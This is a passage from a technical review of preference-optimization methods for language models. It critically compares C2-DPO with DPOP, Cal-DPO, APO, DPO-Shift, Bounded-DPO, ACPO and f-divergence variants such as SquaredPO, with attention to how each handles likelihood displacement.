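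The judge's question was also limited to helpfulness, according to the prompt in the appendix, although a caption in the February preprint describes it as which answer is "more helpful and honest".

### MT-Bench and the rival methods

Asadi and colleagues then tested the two logarithmic variants on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10 in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. C2-DPO scored higher than DPO and three methods that target the same problem: DPOP, which penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability, and Cal-DPO and SPPO, which steer each implicit reward towards a fixed value.

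The paper reports no error bars for this comparison. With 160 scored answers, a gap of 0.1 points in the average could come from GPT-4 rating 16 answers one point higher. Each category has only 10 questions, so differences within a category are even less reliable. GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in the training data and also graded the test, so a method could score well by learning GPT-4's preferences more thoroughly. This is a reason to give some weight to the separate comparison by Claude.

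C2-DPO's result against the rival methods depends on how well the team set those methods up, and the preprints don't describe how the team chose their settings. Independent tests suggest that this could matter. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reports that DPOP and Cal-DPO became unstable when trained on about 100,000 examples for up to five passes, and that Cal-DPO did not reliably prevent displacement. The C2-DPO experiment used fewer examples and a single pass, so it may not have produced the same instability. But a method that works well under one training schedule can fail under another, and testing a single configuration of each method doesn't establish a ranking.

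Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) was designed for repeated rounds in which the model generates new responses, but Asadi and colleagues describe it simply as Cal-DPO without the DPO loss. If they trained with SPPO's loss on the fixed UltraFeedback pairs, the result measures how well that loss performs, not the complete method.

### A larger model and a summarisation task

Asadi and colleagues also trained OLMo-13B-SFT, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the same UltraFeedback data to see whether the gains carry over to larger models. The logarithmic version again did better than DPO. They say that the improvement "may scale to larger models". Their caution is appropriate because the 7-billion and 13-billion models come from different families, so comparing them gives little evidence of how the advantage changes with size. The second result does make it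 less likely that the Zephyr result was peculiar to one model.

The remaining experiment used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with summaries that people had rated. According to the February preprint, the posts came from two forums about relationships. The team trained GPT-J for one pass on the preferred summaries and then applied DPO or C2-DPO. Claude compared the trained models' summaries with the dataset's preferred ones on precision and concision.

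In February, Asadi and colleagues reported that C2-DPO improved on DPO "when using higher temperatures". Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. If a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it picks them at those rates at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.25 it picks the most likely one 99% of the time. Sampling at higher temperatures therefore shows more of the model's distribution.

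That pattern would appear if DPO had moved probability to poor summaries that seldom come first in the model's ranking. Those summaries would rarely be generated at low temperature, so preventing the shift would make little difference there. But the pattern would also appear if C2-DPO merely concentrated probability on fewer tokens, which would make its output less sensitive to temperature whether or not DPO had caused harmful displacement. Measuring the quality of the summaries that gained probability would help distinguish the two explanations.

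The qualification matters because people often run a summariser at low temperature to get its single best summary. The June revision drops the qualification and says only that C2-DPO improves on DPO on this task. It also describes the rejected summary as a random lower-rated alternative, a detail missing from the earlier description of the dataset. Asadi and colleagues don't say whether they reran the experiment or only shortened their account of it.

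The grading template for this task always lists the dataset's summary as A and the model's as B. Unless the team also swapped the order in some comparisons, any position bias in Claude's grading would shift the win rates of both methods. This would affect the comparison between DPO and C2-DPO fairly little, but a win rate above 50% would not by itself show that the model's summaries were better than the human-written ones.

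GPT-J was first trained on preferred summaries. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues expected the log-probability of preferred responses to fall after such training, so this is also an odd setting in which to resist every fall in probability.

### The two probabilities during training

These scores don't show whether C2-DPO controlled displacement. The February preprint has no plot of the preferred and rejected responses' probabilities during training. The June revision adds one comparing DPO with C2-DPO, which Asadi and colleagues mention in one sentence of the summarisation results. They don't say in the text how much either probability changed, or whether C2-DPO kept preferred responses above their reference probability.

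It is unclear whether the penalty's effect on displacement caused the better scores. DPO is the same method with $\lambda=0$, so each comparison covers only two values of $\lambda$, 0 and 0.0002. Results at several values, with the final log-ratios and win rate for each, would show whether less displacement went along with better answers. They would also help locate the value at which the penalty starts to make answers worse.

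The penalty could help simply by limiting how far the model drifts from the reference. Training with DPO for fewer steps or with a larger $\beta$ may do the same, so a carefully tuned DPO run would be a better baseline than a single default one. *Differential Information Distribution* adds the sensible requirement that a method that raises the preferred response's probability should also reduce the DPO loss by about as much as DPO does. Otherwise, the method may avoid displacement by learning less from the preferences.

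### Replication and safety

No independent replication of C2-DPO appears to have been published. A search for one can turn up *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), which introduces an unrelated method also called C²-DPO. That method is meant to stop models that take both images and text from describing objects that aren't in the picture.

In June 2025, Asadi and colleagues, most of whom were at Amazon, said they could not release their code because of intellectual-property constraints, though they hoped to release it later. Another team would have to start from the pseudocode, choose a value for $\beta$ and decide which penalty each label refers to. All the experiments ran on eight Nvidia H100 processors, so hardware is not a serious obstacle.

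Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two datasets and models of up to 13 billion parameters. More importantly, neither dataset tests safety. The clearest lasting harm from displacement appeared in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, whereas C2-DPO's tests measure general helpfulness and summarisation, where displacement may often be benign. A small gain or loss on these tests doesn't establish whether C2-DPO would help with refusals, where displacement is known to be dangerous.

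### The remark on unseen answers

The paper's explanation of displacement changed along with its title. In February, Asadi and colleagues attributed displacement to the loss, which gives only one equation for two unknown probabilities. The June revision puts the in-sample objective first and presents the classification argument as a generalisation. The journal abstract has the same emphasis.

The June revision also drops a remark from the February version that raising the preferred response's probability does not always produce the best model. Asadi and colleagues had called this a "curious observation" and inferred that the best performance usually comes from raising the probability of some unseen answers. They don't say which models or runs the observation describes.

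The inference is weaker than it sounds, because nearly all probability lies on unseen text. Almost any change to the model will raise the probability of some unseen answers and lower that of others, in bad runs as well as good ones. The observation behind the inference is more informative. If the models that gave preferred responses the highest probability were not the best ones, that probability is a poor guide to quality, and a stronger constraint could make a model worse. This agrees with the RLHF analysis, in which the best model often makes both the preferred and rejected responses less likely.

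Displaced probability may not usually go to better answers. Razin and colleagues showed that it can go to answers with the opposite meaning. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Ren and Sutherland found that pushing down rejected responses concentrates probability on the token that was already most likely at each position. The outcome would then depend on how the model already tends to respond. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that also found DPO to be highly sensitive to the fine-tuning before it. A model like Zephyr-7B-SFT, which already answers ordinary questions reasonably well, may move towards other reasonable answers, while a model that tends to comply with unsafe requests could move towards compliance.

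In the June revision, Asadi and colleagues replace the remark with a statement that there is no clear picture of which kinds of responses gain probability, and they repeat the February call for a systematic study. They give no reason for the deletion, so it isn't evidence that the observation was wrong. The theory they added in June even fits the observation, since at the optimum of the in-sample objective, the probability lost by the preferred and rejected responses goes to the best unseen answer. They already had win rates for checkpoints throughout training, and could have tested the observation directly by plotting these against the log-probabilities of the preferred responses.

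## Other limits on the preferred or rejected response

C2-DPO limits the sum of a pair's two log-ratios. Other methods limit the preferred response, the rejected response or both, and several are older than C2-DPO. They are easier to compare on a plane with the preferred response's log-ratio, $\Delta_w$, on the horizontal axis and the rejected response's, $\Delta_l$, on the vertical axis. Training starts at the origin, and moving left means the preferred response has lost probability.

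The margin is positive everywhere below the diagonal $\Delta_l=\Delta_w$. DPO's loss is constant along any line parallel to the diagonal, so DPO permits the whole area below the diagonal, including the lower left, where both responses have lost probability. The logarithmic C2-DPO constraint permits only the line $\Delta_l=-\Delta_w$. Most of the other methods favour the lower right, where the preferred response has gained probability and the rejected one has lost it, but they differ in how strictly they exclude the lower left.

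### DPOP: a penalty when the preferred response falls

Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive, or DPOP, in February 2024, a year before the first C2-DPO preprint. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give its loss, which in terms of the log-ratios is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)-\lambda\beta\max(0,-\Delta_w)\Big)$$

To the right of the vertical axis, DPOP's penalty is zero, so DPOP is the same as DPO. If the preferred response gains 1 nat of log-probability and the rejected one loses 5, DPOP adds no penalty, whereas C2-DPO's penalty pushes the probabilities of both responses up.

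To the left of the axis, the expression inside the sigmoid becomes $\beta\big((1+\lambda)\Delta_w-\Delta_l\big)$, so each nat that the preferred response loses cancels $1+\lambda$ nats of the rejected response's fall. This penalizes displacement without ruling it out, because the loss still decreases if the rejected response falls more than $1+\lambda$ times as far as the preferred one. In the GPT-2 run from the first section, the rejected response had fallen 2.3 times as far at epoch 100 and 2.9 times as far at epoch 1000. At both points, DPOP's loss would be lower than at the start with $\lambda=1$, but higher with $\lambda=2$.

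The effect on each training step is stronger than this suggests. When the preferred response is below its reference probability, DPOP gives $1+\lambda$ times as much weight to raising its log-probability as to lowering that of the rejected response. If $u$ and $v$ are again the gradients of the preferred and rejected log-probabilities, a step on one pair lowers the preferred response's probability only if $\langle u,v\rangle$ exceeds $(1+\lambda)\|u\|^2$. In the invented example with $\langle u,v\rangle=1.1$ and $\|u\|^2=1$, any $\lambda$ above 0.1 prevents this drop.

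Cho and colleagues tested DPOP by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs to observe its long-run behaviour. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. DPOP raised the preferred response's probability, lowered the rejected one's and kept the model close to the reference. DPOP was less successful in a toy task with four prompts and four responses each. It stopped the preferred responses from losing probability, but on one prompt the preferred response barely gained any, and almost all the probability that the rejected response lost went to unseen responses.

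### Cal-DPO and SPPO: a target for each response

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each log-ratio a value to aim for:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)+\Big(\Delta_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(\Delta_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The targets come from assigning a reward of 1/2 to every preferred response and −1/2 to every rejected one, then dividing by $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ they are +5 and −5 nats, a single point on the plane. That point lies on C2-DPO's line, and the algebra shows why. With $a$ and $b$ for the two implicit rewards,

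$$\Big(a-\tfrac12\Big)^2+\Big(b+\tfrac12\Big)^2=\tfrac12(a+b)^2+\tfrac12(a-b-1)^2$$

Both sides expand to $a^2+b^2-a+b+\tfrac12$, so using the targets is equivalent to penalizing half the squared sum of the rewards plus half the squared distance between their difference and 1. The first term is C2-DPO's squared logarithmic penalty. The second is like the IPO loss, with a target twice as large.

In log-ratios, the two squared terms add up to $\tfrac12S^2+\tfrac12(M-1/\beta)^2$, where $S$ is the pair sum and $M$ the margin. Cal-DPO thus contains the C2-DPO penalty with $\lambda=0.5$, which is 2,500 times the weight that Asadi and colleagues used two months later. The squared terms also dominate the DPO term. At the origin with $\beta=0.1$, the gradient of each squared term with respect to its log-ratio has magnitude 10, compared with 0.5 for the DPO term.

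Wu and colleagues proposed SPPO in May 2024. Asadi and colleagues say it lacks only the DPO term, so the two methods are nearly the same at these settings.

Xiao and colleagues say the targets calibrate implicit rewards to the true ones. This is a loose description when the targets are ±1/2, because every pair gets the same average quality and the same quality gap. Even if the targets used the true rewards, a model could match $r/\beta$ on every response only if the normalising sum $Z(x)$ equalled 1.

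In their experiments, the implicit reward of preferred responses fell below zero under DPO and kept rising under Cal-DPO. They trained Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), instructions that a program can check (IFEval) and science questions (ARC). The table includes SLiC, an older method whose loss in their version is $\max(0,1-\beta M)$.

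| Method | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.13 | 2.04 | 3.21 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 1.36 | 10.49 | 61.26 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 1.25 | 11.52 | 60.84 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 1.38 | 12.45 | 55.38 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 2.42 | 21.72 | 63.23 |

DPO made the model worse at mathematics, where displacement from a correct solution should do the most damage, while Cal-DPO made it better. But SLiC came within about one point of Cal-DPO on GSM8K, even though its loss depends only on the margin and doesn't directly control the level of either probability. SLiC and Cal-DPO both stop widening the margin at a finite value, so some of Cal-DPO's advantage over DPO may come from that and not from its penalty on the sum. That would explain less of the IFEval result, where Cal-DPO's lead over SLiC is much larger.

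Xiao and colleagues also compared Cal-DPO with DPOP, using GPT-4 as the judge. Against the preferred summaries in the Reddit TL;DR dataset, DPO won 57.6% of comparisons, DPOP 58.8% and Cal-DPO 59.4%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rates were 59.4% for DPO, 57.9% for DPOP and 64.6% for Cal-DPO. DPOP, which adds only a penalty for lowering the preferred response's probability, did not reliably improve on DPO.

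### APO: should the preferred response rise at all?

All these methods treat a rise in the preferred response's probability as desirable. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that a preference label shows only which of two answers is better. If a model typically writes answers rated 9 out of 10, and the dataset contains pairs rated 8 and 6, making the answers rated 8 more likely can make the model worse. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and about 80% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback came from models that ranked below it.

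Anchored preference optimization (APO) therefore has two main versions. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards, the losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l)\qquad\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\hat r_w)-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)$$

APO-zero is for data that is better than the model's own outputs. It raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, moving the pair towards the lower right of the plane. If a pair's loss is below −1/2, $\sigma(\hat r_w)$ must exceed 1/2, so the preferred response must be above its reference probability.

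APO-down is for data whose responses are worse than the model's own. It deliberately lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers the rejected one more. Before either probability has changed, the loss pushes the preferred response up and down equally, so it directly lowers only the rejected response's probability. As the margin between the two grows, the upward push weakens and the preferred response's probability starts to fall.

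RLHF also lowers the probability of some preferred responses, but its benchmark, $\beta\log Z(x)$, is usually higher than the average reward of the model's answers. RLHF could therefore lower the probability of a preferred response that is only slightly better than average, while APO-zero raises it.

APO-zero also does little to reverse a large displacement. The pull on each response is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r)(1-\sigma(\hat r))$, which is 0.25 at the reference and shrinks in both directions. At the GPT-2 run's epoch-100 value of −3.33, it would be 0.03. C2-DPO's squared penalty instead pulls harder as the pair sum moves away from zero.

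To test the two versions, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

- *off-policy judge* uses UltraFeedback's existing answers and labels;
- *on-policy judge* has GPT-4 Turbo choose between two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself;
- *CLAIR* has GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to one of the model's own answers, and treats the revision as preferred;
- *stronger preferred* pairs the model's answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch.

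They trained for 18 epochs and measured the change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a mixture of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change on the benchmark's June 2024 version over the 18 checkpoints, with the best checkpoint's change in brackets.

| Dataset | Preferred answers compared with the model's | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | mostly worse | −0.74 (1.10) | −1.99 (0.80) | 0.64 (2.70) |
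| On-policy judge | slightly better | 0.56 (4.00) | 0.02 (4.65) | 1.60 (3.65) |
| CLAIR | better | −1.68 (0.55) | 2.93 (7.65) | −5.22 (−1.05) |
| Stronger preferred | better | −6.94 (−5.00) | −2.72 (−1.70) | −12.51 (−6.50) |

The rule about data quality correctly predicted which version of APO would do better on the off-policy and CLAIR data. On the on-policy data, which version did better depends on whether one looks at the average or the best checkpoint. On the stronger-preferred data, all three did worse than plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

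APO-zero outperformed DPO most on CLAIR, whose pairs differ by small edits. This fits Razin and colleagues' theory that similar responses are most prone to displacement. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because for the best checkpoints it was 7.1 points on the June version of the benchmark but only 0.9 on the August version, which has different questions.

On held-out pairs, DPO's implicit rewards tracked APO-zero's early in training and then dropped towards APO-down's, which explains why DPO falls between the two versions.

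### Who uses APO

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with APO after supervised fine-tuning. For the model's reasoning mode, the team took preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. They reported that APO did better than DPO in internal tests.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) adds that the version was APO-zero, which suits preferred answers from a model ten times as large. In the team's trials, APO-zero raised the IFEval score by 15 to 20 percentage points and had the best overall results on other tests. The IFEval gain is relative to the model before any preference training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement DPO would also have produced.

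*EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model for Italian and English, cites SmolLM3 as the precedent for its APO stage. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses APO-zero rather than DPO because its preference pairs differ by as little as one noun phrase, and such pairs are known to cause displacement. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) includes APO-zero in a study of speech synthesis.

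These methods have not generally replaced the original DPO loss. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses that loss on a fixed dataset for its 70-billion-parameter model, then continues with online DPO, in which the model generates new responses during training.

### DPO-Shift: a weaker push on the rejected response

The simplest way to protect the preferred response is to push less hard on the rejected one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

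$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w-f\beta\Delta_l\big)$$

This tilts the lines of equal loss on the plane. The probabilities of both responses can still fall, provided the rejected one falls more than $1/f$ times as far as the preferred one. For $f=0.5$ the boundary is the same as DPOP's with $\lambda=1$, but DPO-Shift also applies the factor when the preferred response is above its reference probability.

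Yang and colleagues prove a trade-off by comparing one training step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. The preferred response's log-probability changes by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle u,v\rangle$. A smoothed measure of how often the margin is positive changes by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\big(\langle u,v\rangle-\|v\|^2\big)$. If the gradients are similar but $v$ is the longer one, the preferred response gains relative to DPO and the margin suffers. (The formulas assume that both losses give the pair the same weight, which is exactly true only at the start.)

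They checked the signs on UltraFeedback's test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B. The inner product $\langle u,v\rangle$ was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the term for the margin was negative for 81.7%. This supports the assumption behind the shared-parameter account of displacement, since pushing down the rejected response usually pushes down the preferred one too. But displacement also requires the inner product to exceed $\|u\|^2$, and they don't report how often it does.

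Training runs with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B followed the predicted pattern. A smaller $f$ gave preferred responses higher probability but lowered *reward accuracy*, the share of test pairs with a positive margin. With $f$ at 0.9 or 0.95, preferred responses were more probable than under DPO, and reward accuracy was almost the same. Setting $f$ to 1.05 made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text.

The trade-off also shows in scores on MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the grader:

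| $f$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

The setting that left the preferred responses with the highest probability produced the worst models. The evidence for an improvement over DPO is weaker. Of the 16 settings Yang and colleagues tried, including schedules that change $f$ during training, 7 beat DPO for Llama and 3 for Qwen. Changing $f$ from 0.9 to 0.95 shifted Llama's score by 0.29 points, more than the best setting's 0.23-point lead over DPO.

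Two further tests favour DPO-Shift, but both reward similarity to the preferred responses. The first measures perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. On held-out preferred responses, perplexity was 4.5 for DPO-Shift with $f=0.95$ and 19.0 for DPO, a difference of 1.4 nats per token. DPO-Shift therefore clearly reduced displacement, but a text can be probable without being what a good model would write. The second test is a head-to-head comparison in which the judge saw the dataset's preferred response and considered how close each answer was to it.

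### Bounded-DPO: a limit on what the rejected response can contribute

Cho and colleagues published Bounded-DPO in June 2025. To remove DPO's degenerate optima, they replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\rm mix}(y_l|x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l|x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)$$

The mixture can never drop below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l|x)$. In log-ratios, the loss becomes

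$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_w-\log(\lambda e^{\Delta_l}+1-\lambda)\big]\Big)$$

With the recommended $\lambda=0.5$, the rejected response can add at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the expression in square brackets. Any further improvement has to come from the preferred response.

This leads to a lower bound. The bracket is zero at the start, and if the loss on a pair has not risen since then, the bracket cannot be negative. So $\Delta_w\ge\log(\lambda e^{\Delta_l}+1-\lambda)$, which is more than $\log(1-\lambda)$, and

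$$\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w|x)$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, the preferred response keeps at least half of its reference probability. On the plane, the bound is a vertical line just left of the axis.

Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one pair. In a larger dataset, the loss on some pairs can rise while the average falls, so the bound may not hold for every pair, but it does hold for the average log-ratio. The loss is a convex function of the bracket, so if the average loss is no higher than at the start, the average bracket can't be negative. The log-probability of preferred responses in the training data therefore falls by at most 0.69 nats on average, compared with 33 nats in the GPT-2 run at epoch 100.

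In Bounded-DPO, the push on the rejected response fades quickly. With $\lambda=0.5$, the push starts half as strong as the pull on the preferred response, as in DPO-Shift with $f=0.5$. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats, the push is less than 1% as strong as the pull. After that, training is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response, with less weight on pairs that the model already separates well. The method's optimum for a single pair gives the preferred response a probability of 1, which is a poor goal if that response is mediocre.

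The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models, trained on UltraFeedback for IFEval and on a reasoning dataset for GSM8K. DPO+NLL is the DPO loss plus the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| SPPO | 26.57 | | |
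| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO leads every column by a small margin. One percentage point on IFEval is about five of its 541 prompts, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The consistency across columns is mildly encouraging, but another training run could change the ranking.

### ACPO: a coefficient that depends on the margin

*ACPO*, from March 2026, also scales down the rejected term, in models that process images and text. It replaces DPO-Shift's fixed factor with one that adapts during training:

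$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat\alpha\,\hat r_l),\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\hat r_w-\tau}{\hat r_l},\qquad \tau=\delta\,(|y_w|+|y_l|)$$

Here $\tau$ is a target margin proportional to the combined length of the two responses, with $\delta=0.1$. The experiments keep $\hat\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.95, and gradient descent treats it as a constant. The push on the rejected response weakens once the margin passes its target. Suppose the implicit rewards are +10 for the preferred response and −20 for the rejected one. If the responses total 400 tokens, the target is 40 and the formula gives 1.5, which the upper limit reduces to 0.95. If they total 200 tokens, the target is 20 and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.5.

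The paper interprets $\delta=0.1$ as an advantage of 0.1 nats per token. But the implicit rewards already include a factor of $\beta=0.1$, so the target is 1 nat per token, ten times as large.

ACPO's adaptive coefficient should matter very little for a single pair. Whenever $\hat\alpha$ lies between its limits, the expression inside the sigmoid equals $\tau$, so the weight on the pair's gradient is $\sigma(-\tau)$, or about $10^{-13}$ at 300 tokens. The pair has therefore almost stopped influencing training by the time the coefficient drops, and until then ACPO is usually DPO-Shift with $f=0.95$. The adaptation could still have an effect because ACPO computes one coefficient for a whole batch, which includes pairs that have made less progress. It could also matter early in training, when a rejected response that has gained probability makes the formula negative and sets the coefficient to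 0.3.

The experiments used InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and about 320,000 proprietary preference pairs. In the run shown, DPO ended with average implicit rewards of about +2 for preferred responses and −25 for rejected ones, while ACPO ended at about +10 and −20. DPO-Shift, with $f=0.95$, achieved roughly half of ACPO's gain for preferred responses.

ACPO clearly kept preferred responses more probable than DPO did. But DPO's +2 is still above the reference, so the DPO run shows no displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. ACPO's pair sum was strongly negative, so a C2-DPO penalty would have opposed this result even though the probabilities of both responses moved in the intended directions.

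On POPE, a test of whether models can tell if particular objects appear in an image, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.48 before preference training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. On MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions about images, the scores were 0.480, 0.500 and 0.570. ACPO's improvements over DPO on the main hallucination benchmarks were significant in a statistical test over benchmark questions, but the test doesn't cover variation between training runs. Other teams can't repeat the experiment exactly because the preference data is private.

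### The same margin at three places on the plane

The table shows each loss at the origin and at three points with a margin of 42.3 nats, the GPT-2 run's margin at epoch 100. The last column is the run's actual position at that epoch. All rows use $\beta=0.1$. The losses have different scales, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Loss | Start (0, 0) | Preferred up, rejected down (21, −21) | Preferred unchanged (0, −42) | Both down (−33, −76) |
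|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| C2-DPO, logarithmic and squared, $\lambda=0.0002$ | 0.69 | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.39 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=1$ | 0.69 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.34 |
| Cal-DPO | 50.7 | 522 | 1,416 | 6,451 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.78 | −0.49 | −0.03 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.95 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.041 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.95$ | 0.69 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
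| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 3.30 |

For pairs totaling more than about 40 tokens, ACPO's values match those of DPO-Shift with $f=0.95$. Cal-DPO's loss is higher at all three points than at the start because its target margin is only 10 nats.

C2-DPO, Cal-DPO and Bounded-DPO all assign a higher loss to the displaced point than to no training. DPO-Shift with $f=0.95$ gives the displaced point nearly the same loss as the other two points, yet in practice that setting cut perplexity on preferred responses from 19.0 to 4.5, so its effect must come mainly from the path training takes. In the invented example with $\langle u,v\rangle=1.1$ and $\|u\|^2=1$, weakening the rejected term by 5% changes the preferred response's movement per step from −0.1 to −0.045. A small change in the balance between the two gradients can therefore remove more than half of the displacement, even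 when the loss would permit all of it.

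## Changing the penalty that ties the model to the reference

Most of the remedies so far alter the DPO loss directly. Another approach is to alter the RLHF objective and derive a new loss from it. The KL penalty is the obvious part to change, because it only weakly penalizes the collapse of a single response's probability. As $\pi(y|x)$ goes to zero, so does that response's term in the penalty, $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$.

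### Other divergences, other losses

The KL divergence belongs to a family called *f-divergences*. Each member applies some function $f$, with $f(1)=0$, to the ratio between a response's probability under the trained model and under the reference model:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y|x)}\right)$$

The function $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence. If $D_f$ replaces it in the RLHF objective, a small increase in a response's probability changes the objective at the rate $r(x,y)-\beta f'(\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio for that response. At the optimum, all responses with positive probability have the same rate. For a pair, this means

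$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta f'(\rho_w)-\beta f'(\rho_l)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model then gives the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(\rho_w)-\beta f'(\rho_l)\big)$. With the KL divergence, $f'(t)=\log t+1$. The ones cancel, which leaves the DPO loss. For any other $f$, the quantity $\beta f'(\rho)$ takes over the role of the implicit reward.

Wang and colleagues derived this loss in 2024 for convex $f$. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, Pipano and three colleagues, who had all worked on C2-DPO, show that $f$ need not be convex. They prove that, for a smooth $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity.

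The three-response toy case shows what goes wrong when the slope at zero is finite. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Let $\beta=0.5$ and use the chi-squared divergence, $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$, whose slope at zero is −1. The best model gives A no probability, B 0.12 and C 0.88. The formula above then gives a reward gap of 0.2 between B and A, but the true gap is 1. An infinite slope prevents this, because giving a small enough probability to a response that had none would reduce the penalty by more than any finite reward could offset.

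### Where the function has its minimum

Many functions pass this test, so Pipano and colleagues add a condition meant to prevent displacement. They call $f$ *displacement-resistant* if its minimum is at 1 or above. To show why the location of the minimum matters, they generalise the in-sample argument from C2-DPO, in which penalising only the responses in the dataset leads to the same loss as the full penalty. Suppose $f$ has its only minimum at some $c$ between 0 and 1, and some unseen response is at least as good as those in the dataset. Then at the optimum of the in-sample objective, every response in the dataset has at most $c$ times its reference probability. For $t\log t$, $c$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37.

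The proof shows that this condition is necessary for avoiding a forced fall at that optimum, but not that it is sufficient, as they acknowledge. With $c=1$, the result still implies that no response in the dataset ends above its reference probability. Training can also go well without the condition. DPO doesn't meet it, yet Razin and colleagues found subsets of data on which DPO made preferred responses more probable.

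A more basic problem is that the position of the minimum depends on how one writes $f$. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ moves the minimum, but it doesn't change the divergence, since the probabilities of both models sum to one, or the loss, since it adds the same constant to both slopes. For example, the function $t\log t-t+1$ gives exactly the KL divergence and the DPO loss, and its minimum is at 1. DPO therefore also comes from a displacement-resistant function, so the condition can't explain why another loss would behave better.

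A more useful difference between losses is how steeply $f$ rises as the ratio approaches zero.

### SquaredPO

The function that Pipano and colleagues choose is $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$. It is not convex, it has its minimum at 1, and its slope, $(\log t)/t$, goes to minus infinity at zero. The resulting penalty is the average of half the squared log-ratio over the reference model's responses, so a response that loses 2 nats adds as much to it as an equally common one that gains 2. In terms of the log-ratios $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$, the loss, called SquaredPO, is

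$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta_w e^{-\Delta_w}-\beta\,\Delta_l e^{-\Delta_l}\Big)$$

This is DPO with a separate coefficient for each response, equal to $\beta$ divided by the response's current ratio. The coefficient grows as the response loses probability.

Their tests use chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), from Huang and colleagues, as a baseline. The chi-squared function alone fails the slope test, so χPO adds $t\log t$ to it. The slope becomes $t+\log t$, and the minimum is at $t=0.567$.

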